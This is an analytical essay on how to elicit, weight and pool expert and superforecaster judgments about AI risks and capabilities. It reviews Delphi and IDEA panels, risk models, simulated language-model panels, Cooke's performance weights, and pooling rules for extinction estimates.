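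Nobody can check the forecasts until 2030, and even then it will be difficult, because analysts will have to decide such things as how much financial loss AI caused by increasing inequality and what counts as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The scale also has a gap, because a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for such a study may be unusually worried and may give less well-calibrated probabilities than practised forecasters, and feedback from similar colleagues can't correct a bias that the whole group shares.

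Murray, Papadatos and colleagues used IDEA on a narrower question. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to successfully develop and install malware with help from AI models of increasing ability. They gave the experts a 25% baseline for criminals without AI, and described each model by the hardest Cybench task it could solve. Experts had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The average estimate was 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for models that could solve the hardest tasks.

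Seven experts answered every question, and the organisers excluded two people's responses because later conversations confirmed that they had misread the question. IDEA's discussion step is meant to catch such misunderstandings, so five minutes of discussion was probably too short. The two discussion groups' estimates also differed by nearly 17 percentage points on average. No one has compared these estimates with real attacks, which would require knowing how many attempts fail.

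### Risk models and simulated panels

Analysts can combine many such estimates into a model of total harm, much as the Reactor Safety Study combined the failure rates of components. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps. The analyst chooses a scenario, breaks it into parts, and estimates each part without AI. The analyst then selects benchmarks that indicate what AI can do, and experts estimate how each level of ability would change the parts. Finally, a computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total harm. For cyberattacks, the harm in a year is

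number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Breaking a problem into parts helps experts concentrate on what they know and shows where they disagree. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that most of the disagreement about AI's economic effects came from different views of what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and less of it from different views of how soon such systems would arrive.

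But errors in the parts multiply. If experts overestimate each of five probabilities by a factor of 1.5, the product will be too high by a factor of 7.6. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns that most current models treat the parts as independent, although a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Assuming independence usually makes the ranges for total harm too narrow, because experts who misjudge AI at one step are likely to misjudge it in the same direction at others.

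The risk models have hardly been tested against actual events. In one experiment, Murray, Barrett and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and the expert objected to all three. This shows that a reviewer can catch planted errors, but not that the remaining numbers were right.

Jackson and colleagues recommend checking individual parts of a risk model with randomized trials. For example, a model that relied on the median forecast for the laboratory trial with novices would have overstated the novices' success with AI about fivefold.

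Language models can also stand in for the experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave copies of a model five professional roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and had another copy summarise their arguments between rounds. To test accuracy, they hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it in a single round from the other systems' scores. The two most advanced models they used were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

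Unlike most human panels' forecasts on AI risk, the simulated experts' estimates could be checked against real scores. However, filling a gap in a table of published scores is much easier than forecasting. On one of the three benchmarks, the largest error came when the hidden system outperformed every system the panel had seen, which is the normal situation when forecasting AI progress. The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

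Simulated panels also became more uniform after sharing summaries. In a replication of a study on ransomware, the average difference between roles played by the same model fell from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points. The difference between models hardly changed, going from 4.8 to 4.4 points. Five roles played by one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between different models.

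Simulated panels may be most useful at present for testing questions before human experts see them. In the ransomware study, the background sheet said that 30% of victims paid and that those who paid gave $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures, although the question concerned only the victims who paid. Their written reasoning exposed the ambiguity, which organisers could fix in minutes. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

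| Procedure | What it estimated | Check against outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Debate in the 2022 tournament | Threats to humanity and shorter-run indicators | 38 questions scored, but not the effect of debate |
| Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues | Harm from 24 AI risks by 2030 | None yet |
| IDEA workshop by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues | Criminals' success with malware | None |
| Risk models by Murray, Barrett and colleagues | Yearly damage from cyberattacks | Very little |
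| Simulated panels by Lorenz and Fritz | Benchmark scores of existing AI systems | Accurate estimates, but ranges too narrow |

### A protocol for the next panel

The following steps would address the errors described above with modest extra work. Evidence from other fields supports the discussion step, and the rest are reasonable precautions that a panel should test as it uses them.

1. Ask for probabilities one, two and five years ahead as well as for the years of 10%, 50% and 90% probability, and show experts any conflict between their answers.
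2. Ask for the expert's own probability separately from any forecast of how the panel will vote.
3. Supply a dated baseline with its margin of error, a chart of several years' data, and the growth rate that each answer implies.
4. Show small probabilities both as percentages and as "1 in N", beside familiar risks of different sizes.
5. Try the questions on a few outsiders and a simulated panel, and have the outsiders explain each question in their own words.
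6. Collect private estimates with ranges and reasons, hold a discussion in groups of about five, and then collect private revisions.
7. Include calibration questions in the same format as the target questions.
8. Choose the pooling method in advance, and publish the mean, the median and every anonymous answer from both rounds.

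## Whether weighting by track record beats equal weights

Calibration questions take a lot of work to write, and that work is worthwhile only if the resulting weights give better forecasts than a plain average. Researchers have tested this mainly outside AI, with panels on subjects such as volcanoes, invasive fish, air traffic control and infectious disease. Performance weights have usually done better than equal weights, but by much less than the first comparisons suggested. In the recent studies, most of the advantage comes from narrower ranges rather than better calibration.

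### How 320 experts scored

The best evidence comes from 33 studies that governments, foundations and universities commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 calibration questions, most often ten. Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of the 320 experts they assessed, or 27%, scored above 0.05 for statistical accuracy. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. With ten questions, a score below 0.0001 means that at least five true values fell outside the expert's 90% ranges. Correlated errors may explain some of the scores just under 0.05, but they are unlikely to explain so many extremely low ones.

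All these people were established experts, so professional standing didn't guarantee sensible ranges. Still, about four in five panels included at least one expert who scored above 0.05, and two thirds included at least two. Performance weights are meant to find those people.

Equal weights can offset overconfidence, because averaging experts who disagree widens the range. Every equal-weight combination in the 33 studies had a statistical accuracy score of at least 0.04, while most of the individual experts scored lower than that. The plain average is therefore a strong competitor to weighting by track record, and its main fault is that its ranges are too wide.

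### The Great Lakes study

One of the 33 studies estimated the damage from invasive species that ships had carried into the Great Lakes. Nobody could observe this directly, because it meant comparing the lakes with what they would have been like if the St Lawrence Seaway had never opened them to ocean-going ships. Rothlisberger and colleagues asked nine experts 41 target questions, plus 13 calibration questions about 2006 figures that US agencies had not yet published, such as the commercial fish catch and spending on sport fishing.

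| Expert or combination | Statistical accuracy score | Information score (target questions) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 6 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 65% |
| Expert 2 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 35% |
| Expert 5 | 0.0007 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Experts 3, 4 and 7 | 0.0001 | 1.17 to 1.52 | 0 |
| Expert 1 | 0.00004 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Expert 8 | 0.000005 | 1.37 | 0 |
| Expert 9 | 0.000000002 | 2.34 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0.044 | 0.28 | |
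| Performance weights | 0.928 | 0.42 | |

Expert 9 had the highest information score and by far the worst statistical accuracy, while expert 6 had the lowest information score and the best accuracy. Weighting by track record gave weight only to experts 6 and 2. Equal weights produced similar median estimates of the damage, but their 90% ranges were on average 34% wider. The choice of weights therefore mattered more for worst-case planning than for a central estimate.

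### Why scoring on the same questions flatters the weights

The combination scored 0.928 on the same 13 questions that set its weights. A score measured this way is too high, because some experts do well on a particular set of questions by luck. Suppose nine experts are perfectly calibrated and err independently. Their statistical accuracy scores would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so the highest would average about 0.9. An analyst who gave all the weight to the top scorer could report a score of about 0.9, but that expert would average only about 0.5 on new questions.

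Performance weights beat equal weights in 31 of the 33 studies conducted after 2006, when compared on the questions used to set the weights. This comparison uses the combined score, which is statistical accuracy multiplied by information. Comparing them on the target questions would be fairer, but analysts rarely learn the answers. They learned them in only two of the 45 studies conducted up to 2006, and in none of the 33 later ones.

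Analysts therefore use cross-validation. They set the weights using some of the calibration questions (the training set) and score the result on the rest (the test set). Ten questions can be split into eight for training and two for testing in 45 ways, and analysts average the scores over all 45. Luck on the training questions then can't improve the score on the test questions.

Testing performance weights on questions that weren't used to set them can greatly reduce their apparent advantage. In the Great Lakes study, which best illustrates the method's appeal, the combined score with performance weights was more than ten times the score with equal weights when the analysts used the same questions to set and test the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that the ratio fell to 1.02 on separate test questions, so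 the study provides almost no evidence that the weights would improve new forecasts.

### Results on separate questions

Across many studies, performance weights still tend to beat equal weights. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke took 13 panels with at least 16 calibration questions and used each half of the questions to predict the other half. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani later tried every possible split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke corrected errors in the Eggstaff team's code and applied it to the 33 newer studies, using 80% of the questions for training. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended that test to 49 studies, including the same 33.

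| Test | Studies | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke, halves | 13 | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, every split | 62 | 45 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% for training | 33 | 26 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% for training | 49 | 42 studies |

If the two kinds of weights were equally good, performance weights would win 26 or more of 33 studies only about one time in a thousand. The typical gain was moderate, with the ratio of combined scores averaging 1.44 in the 33 studies and 1.63 in the 49. Individual ratios ranged from 0.44 in a study of surgical procedures to about 7.5 in one on errors by flight crews.

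Performance weights did better than equal weights because they gave narrower ranges, although they were slightly worse calibrated. In the 49 studies, the average statistical accuracy score on test questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide.

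Whether this is a good exchange depends on how well the test detects overconfidence, and a test set of two questions detects it poorly. A combination that misses one of two true values still has a statistical accuracy score of about 0.19, while one that misses five of ten can score at most 0.014. Small test sets shrink differences in accuracy but not in information. This favors whichever combination has the narrower ranges, contrary to Colson and Cooke's argument that a weak test affects both kinds of weights equally.

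Cooke's split-half test is less open to this objection, because every test set had at least eight questions. Performance weights had a higher statistical accuracy score than equal weights in 13 of the 26 comparisons, the same score in six and a lower one in seven. In those studies, at least, narrower ranges did not generally come with worse calibration. The weights also had a better basis than in most modern studies, which ask fewer questions.

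Across the 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found almost no correlation between the number of questions asked and the gain from weighting by track record (rank correlation 0.01). Having a well-calibrated expert on the panel mattered more. The ratio of combined scores averaged 1.54 when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.05 and 1.14 when it was not, so weighting can't do much for a panel on which everyone is badly calibrated.

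### Getting closer to the truth

For users who want only a single best estimate, how the answers are combined matters more than the weights. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200 with either equal or performance weights.

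Across 570 such predictions, averaging the medians gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times that of the median of the equal-weight distribution. Cooke and colleagues call these improvements of 65% and 46%, but they are reductions in error of 39% and 32%. Compared with equal weights, performance weights reduced the error by only about 12% (1.46/1.65 ≈ 0.88). The calculation also seems to use the same questions that set the weights, so the benefit on new questions is probably smaller.

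Eggstaff and colleagues tested the weights on separate questions from those used to set them. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions come from splitting the same 62 studies in every possible way, so they provide much less evidence than 75 million independent forecasts would. The 74% figure also doesn't measure how much closer the performance-weighted medians were.

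### Whether the differences between experts are luck

Performance weights can help only if the differences between experts last from one question to the next. An expert may score badly just because of tiredness or an unlucky choice of questions. To test whether the differences last, Cooke and colleagues made 1,000 scrambled versions of each of the 49 panels. In each version, they randomly assigned the real answers to each question among imaginary experts, so that no imaginary expert had a consistent style.

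If luck explained the differences between experts, the real panels' average statistical accuracy would exceed the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

Cooke and colleagues also argue that the result refutes the assumption that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights, but that doesn't follow. Even if experts differ in skill, ten questions may be too few to show reliably who is better, and a plain average can cancel the errors of people with unequal skill. Only a direct test of the combined judgments can settle which weights work better.

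### The critics and Cooke's replies

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested performance weights on questions that had not been used to set them. Clemen left out one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, there would be a 21% chance of at least 9 wins. Cooke checked half of the figures and confirmed them.

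Cooke objects that leaving out a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts, one who gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and one who gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well and their average forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for the omitted toss gives tails only a 32% chance. Leaving out one of the heads likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%.

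The problem is real, although an exactly even split of heads and tails exaggerates it. Cooke's later tests have a milder version. Leaving out two of the ten tosses removes two heads or two tails 44% of the time, which gives one expert sixteen times the other's weight. Performance weights won most of the later tests despite this handicap. Clemen's result is consistent with those tests. If performance weights win 73% of the time, as they did in the tests by Eggstaff and colleagues, they would still win nine or fewer of 14 studies about a third of the time. Clemen was right that the early evidence was weak, but the later evidence favors Cooke.

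*The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) used the same leave-one-out method on 40 studies and found no significant difference between performance and equal weights. Lin and Cheng's earlier analysis of 28 studies had favoured performance weights. Cooke replies that their calculations don't match the published scores. For a study of space debris, for example, they gave performance weights a combined score of 0.000006, while Cooke lists 0.25. Such large discrepancies are a good reason to set their results aside until someone explains the differences. But Cooke's list covers the earlier analysis, so it doesn't show that errors produced the 2009 result, which was less favourable to performance weights.

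Critics have a stronger case when they object that the weights are unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of those questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not the particular weights in any one study.

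The optimal weights also often reduce a panel to one expert. This happened in 15 of the 33 studies with global weights, which stay the same for every question, and in 13 with item weights. Colson and Cooke explain that adding a second expert usually dilutes the best one's answers. The later tests give this view some support, because the average ratio of combined scores was 2.0 where one expert had all the weight and 1.4 elsewhere. However, those panels may have had an outstanding member. Lin and Cheng found that both performance and equal weights did significantly better than the best expert alone.

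Analysts can avoid the problem by lowering the cutoff. Willy Aspinall, who has led many applications of the classical model, prefers to set it low enough that every expert keeps some weight. Cooke considers this inconsistent with the theory behind the scores but acknowledges that it has worked well in practice. A lower cutoff won't restore much influence to experts whose scores are thousands of times lower than the best expert's, but it can keep several good experts in the result.

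Clemen also asked whether experts have a reason to be honest on each question. The classical model rewards honesty only in the long run, and Cooke defends this choice with an example in which two forecasters each give 100 forecasts of rain at 5%, 100 at 15%, and so on up to 95%. It rains exactly as often as the first one predicts. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The quadratic score, which rewards honesty on every question, ranks the second forecaster higher, at 0.835 compared with 0.665, even though the second is badly calibrated. Cooke sees this as a fault in the score, but anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster. Clemen's argument is stronger on this point, since a short study gives experts no firm guarantee that honesty will be rewarded.

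Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, question whether weighting experts unequally helps. In a reply with the same title, Cooke objects that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on how experts had performed. This omission is serious in a dispute about whether a method works, and the data mostly favour performance weights.

Public data on calibration questions can't settle whether the weights suit the target questions, though. Cooke, interviewed in *Building on Foundations* (Nane and Hanea, 2021), responds to this common doubt by asking whether you would give equal weight on the remaining questions to an expert who was accurate and informative on the calibration questions and one who was massively overconfident. Most people would not, and the scrambling test suggests they would be right. But this argument justifies reducing the influence of badly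 overconfident experts, not a precise division such as 65% and 35%. Cross-validation shows only that skill carries over between calibration questions in the same study, so the critics' doubt remains reasonable when the target questions are very different from those.

Much of the favourable evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Mazzuchi, for example, worked on both the Eggstaff study and the 2020 analysis with Cooke. The data are public, so outsiders can repeat the tests. Still, Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that specialists disagree about how best to combine judgments.

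### Citations, peer rankings and averaged quantiles

One proposed way to weight experts without calibration questions is to give more weight to those whom other scientists cite more often. In their 2018 review, Colson and Cooke report that this can produce combinations with "unacceptably low" statistical accuracy. The researchers who tested the idea also found no support for limiting panels to people with a strong publication record.

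Experts can also rank each other. Burgman and colleagues examined six panels and found that these rankings correlated with years of experience and publications but not with performance. Aspinall and Cooke also found that peer rankings matched scores poorly. Experts seem to recognise which colleagues know the subject well, but not which ones know the limits of their knowledge. Only a few studies have tested peer rankings, fewer than have tested performance weights.

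Another shortcut is to weight experts equally but average their quantiles instead of their distributions. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. Averaging the distributions gives a wide distribution that covers both experts' ranges.

Averaged quantiles had a statistical accuracy score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies and below 0.0001 in four. They gave more informative ranges than averaged distributions in all but one study, but had a lower combined score in 23. Neither method uses the calibration answers to set its weights, so this comparison doesn't need cross-validation. An analyst without calibration questions should therefore average the distributions, even though the ranges are wider.

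## How to weight AI experts today

Weighting experts' forecasts of long-run dangers by their scores on short-run questions makes sense only if accuracy about the near future predicts accuracy about the distant future. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such dangers, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The evidence since then supports using track records to weight near-term forecasts of AI capabilities, but gives little reason to let them determine the weights for forecasts of catastrophe.

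### Whether a good short-run record carries over

Giving more weight to forecasters with good track records changes a pooled forecast of extinction only if their estimates differ from those of less accurate forecasters. It improves the forecast only if their estimates are also closer to the truth, which nobody can check yet. The 2022 tournament could therefore test only whether the estimates differed, and the Forecasting Research Institute found near-zero correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk.

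This result rules out a strong link but not a moderate one. Even with scores for all 169 participants, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.15. Scores on 38 questions also partly reflect luck, which shrinks any correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25), hard to distinguish from zero.

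Scoring accuracy across all subjects together may also have hidden a link between accuracy on AI and worry about AI. Expecting fast technical progress helped on the AI questions and hurt on the climate ones, so the two effects could cancel out. The group results are consistent with such a link, because the experts forecast the AI benchmarks better and were more worried about extinction. But the benchmark results were close to being a single event, so a correlation based on them would mostly identify people who had expected better language models.

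Epoch AI found a similar null result in the AI Digest survey. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents with earlier dates tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, which made them more accurate on tests where AI beat the median forecast and less accurate on the others. On FrontierMath, where the outcome was 40.7%, forecasts of 35% and 46% would have been almost equally wrong.

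Some disagreements about timelines would remain no matter how many benchmark questions experts answered. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that HLMI is decades away. They differ crucially on how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI, so they could predict the same scores for next year and still disagree about the 2030s.

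For now, neither worried forecasters nor sceptics can cite short-run scores as a reason to prefer their own estimates of catastrophe. The tournament's organisers plan to compare accuracy on questions due in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which will at least show whether forecasters who are accurate over one horizon are also accurate over the next.

### What 25-year forecasts in other fields show

The best evidence on long-range forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 1988 and 1997, he asked small groups of specialists and other well-informed people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which national borders would change. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

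*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up, reports how well forecasters separated the countries where the event happened from those where it didn't. A forecaster's score is the chance that they gave a higher probability to a country where it happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
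| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The specialists' short-run advantage on nuclear weapons lasted for 25 years and grew, but they had no significant advantage on borders at any horizon. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country needs the technology, the money and a motive to build a nuclear weapon, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons.

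Benchmark scores are probably regular enough for forecasting skill to last over several years. Extinction is harder to forecast because it is a different question with a different time horizon, and there are no past cases to learn the causes from.

The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which resembles AI catastrophe more closely.

| Chance that someone uses nuclear weapons in combat within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
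|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists scored better over the first 25 years because no nuclear war occurred. If a war had broken out before 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. When the forecast event doesn't occur, the lowest probabilities score best, whether or not they were right. Giving the specialists more weight would also hardly change the forecasts for 50 and 100 years, on which the groups agree.

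This is limited evidence for general conclusions. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, they judged about one country a minute, and Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects to give them a fair chance. Other studies add little. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found past forecasting exercises hard to learn from, partly because many forecasts were too vague to score.

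Calibration can also worsen at horizons much shorter than 25 years. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes a New York Fed analysis of professional economic forecasts from 1982 to 2022. The forecasters were fairly accurate about the near term but overconfident a year or two ahead. An expert whose one-year ranges on AI are about right may still give five-year ranges that are much too narrow, so analysts should score each horizon separately.

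### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the safest starting point for forecasts of catastrophe, because no expert has a record on such questions. Tetlock and colleagues compared a plain average with a statistical method designed to detect and combine the different information forecasters hold. The statistical method was more accurate at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average was slightly better at 25. One explanation is that disagreement about the distant future is mostly noise, which averaging reduces.

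However, weighting individuals equally gives larger groups more weight. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more than five times as many experts as superforecasters, so a plain average of its members would give the experts about 85% of the weight. The organisers would have set that balance through recruiting, perhaps unintentionally. It is better to choose each group's weight openly and then average within each group.

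The case for performance weights is strongest for near-term capabilities. In other fields, these weights have usually beaten equal weights by a moderate margin, and in AI the calibration questions can closely match the targets. For example, experts can be weighted by how well they forecast this year's score on a benchmark when the target is next year's score. Getting enough questions is difficult, though. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, advise organisers with ample resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. Ten AI questions, several of which depend on the same advance, can't identify skill nearly as precisely.

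Weighting experts by their scores from a single period is also risky. In a year of unusually fast progress, experts who always expect fast progress will score best, even if they noticed nothing that others missed. If progress then slows, their extra weight will make the panel's forecasts less accurate. Analysts should look for members who forecast well both when AI progressed faster than expected and when it progressed more slowly, or in subjects that progressed at different speeds.

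An expert can also be good at forecasting capabilities and poor at forecasting how people will use them. The AI Digest respondents, for instance, did much better on benchmarks than on revenue and public concern. Separate weights for capability, adoption and harm allow for this. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke-style weights for each subject on panels of language models. These weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure, and helped most when a model was unreliable in some subjects but not others. However, each subject needs its own calibration questions, and the weights were less stable with fewer questions.

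Separate weights also let an analyst use the near-term record without assuming that it applies directly to extinction. Suppose the analyst trusts the experts more on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but trusts both groups equally on what it would do. Assuming very powerful AI arrives by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of extinction at about 1.5% or more. The experts' 3% allows for the possibility that such AI never arrives, so it would presumably be at least as high on the same assumption. Weighting the two groups equally gives at least 2.25%. If such AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2070, the overall risk is at least 2%, compared with 1.7% from averaging the two headline figures.

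A more cautious way to use track records is to exclude only members who are clearly miscalibrated and weight the rest equally. This relies on the best-supported finding from engineering studies, that some experts are consistently much more overconfident than others, and avoids fine distinctions that ten questions can't justify. The test for miscalibration must allow for shared trends, so expert B in the earlier example should stay, because such trends could explain their low score. This is probably the best rule for most AI panels until they have several dozen resolved questions from more than one year.

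### Correcting a bias that the whole panel shares

Weighting can't remove an error that every panel member makes, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates. If all members expect a benchmark score between 30% and 50%, and the score reaches 70%, every weighted average is at least 20 points too low. To correct such an error, the analyst has to change the forecasts themselves.

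Forecasts of AI capabilities may need such a correction. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Alexander argues that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some specialists don't see a problem with their methods.

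For a quantity that grows by multiplication, the analyst can compare forecast and actual growth on a logarithmic scale. In the AI Digest survey, the median revenue forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, and actual growth was 4.75 times. The ratio of the logarithms is

ln 4.75 / ln 3.4 ≈ 1.27.

If the same people now expect revenue to triple, the full correction raises their forecast to 3^1.27, or about 4 times current revenue. But one miss is weak evidence of a lasting bias, so an analyst might apply only half the correction, which gives 3^1.14, or about 3.5 times.

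Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already, as superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel seem to have done. They may even have overcorrected, as some AI Digest respondents did after the o3 announcement. Applying a full correction to forecasts they have already revised would adjust for the same error twice.

The correction must also come from the same kind of question as the forecast being corrected. An analysis of an earlier AI tournament, which Open Philanthropy quotes, found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference. Raising all these forecasts to correct for the benchmark error would have made most of them worse.

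We can't correct forecasts of catastrophe in the same way, because we have no outcomes from which to estimate a correction. Forecasters who underestimate capabilities don't necessarily underestimate harm. For example, in the laboratory trial with novices, forecasters overestimated how many people would succeed with AI's help.

### Pooling 3% and 0.38%

The 2022 tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100, 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, show how much the analyst's choices matter. If the experts get a weight w, the weighted average is

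p = w · 0.03 + (1 − w) · 0.0038.

The geometric mean of odds averages the logarithms of the odds instead:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = w · ln(0.03 / 0.97) + (1 − w) · ln(0.0038 / 0.9962).

The table applies both rules with equal weights and with the two ratios from the tournament's AI questions. The ratio is 3 to 1 if the four results were a single surprise and 65 to 1 if they were independent.

| Weight on experts compared with superforecasters | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
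|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 to 1 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 65 to 1 | 3.0% | 2.9% |

Moving from equal weights to 3-to-1 weights raises the average by about 0.7 percentage points. Keeping equal weights but switching to the geometric mean lowers it by about 0.6 points. The pooling rule therefore matters about as much as the weights, so an analyst should justify both.

Using either ratio as a weight assumes that the group with the better record on benchmarks has the same advantage on extinction. The analyst can allow for doubt about this. If λ is the chance that the record carries over, and r is the experts' weight if it does, then

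w = λ · r + (1 − λ) / 2.

With λ at 20%, the average is 1.8% for the 3 to 1 ratio and 1.9% for the 65 to 1 ratio. So for someone who doubts that benchmark skill carries over, the number of independent surprises in the tournament makes little difference to the average. The value of λ is a personal judgment, but writing it down lets readers substitute their own.

The average of probabilities is the better rule for this question, and anyone who thinks one group is right but can't tell which should use it. The geometric mean gives more influence to the superforecasters' lower figure, and their record on AI doesn't justify that. Under either rule, analysts should publish both medians next to the combined number, because the medians differ by a factor of eight.

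### Who counts as an expert, and who has a stake

Few people understand both AI and the field in which it might cause harm, such as virology or computer security. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought meaningful estimates require people who know both. Some suggested skilled general forecasters as a partial substitute, but it is unclear whether such forecasters can judge how much an AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. Credentials alone are a poor guide to forecasting skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein distinguish this skill from the expertise shown on a CV, and say that only scored forecasts can demonstrate it. They rank measures of expertise last among five kinds of evidence about skill.

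When outcomes are decades away, some researchers score people on how close their forecasts are to the panel's consensus or how well they predict other members' answers. Closeness to the consensus is a dangerous measure for AI panels because it rewards members who share the panel's bias. The evidence on predicting other people's answers is inconsistent. In the 2022 tournament, people who predicted others' answers well gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites this as one of three reasons for trusting superforecasters over experts. Another is the "scant evidence" on the two groups' track records, but results on the AI benchmarks have since favoured the experts.

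In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers that might have experiences of their own, respondents who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to expect the number of such minds to grow faster. But none of the correlations remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the measure of skill used only two questions. Neither study gives a good reason to set weights this way.

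Specialists may also exaggerate dangers that make their own work seem important. Tetlock and colleagues expected this of nuclear proliferation specialists and found the opposite. When specialists gave a country more than an even chance of declaring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters. AI may be different, because Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. They may expect the danger to come late, or people may follow their convictions more freely when no one will check the answer soon.

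Employees of AI companies are harder to weight because they know about unreleased results, but may profit if investors expect fast progress and can sometimes influence the outcome, for example by delaying a model. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That is a sound rule for whoever runs the panel and resolves the questions, but excluding every employee from the panel would waste their knowledge.

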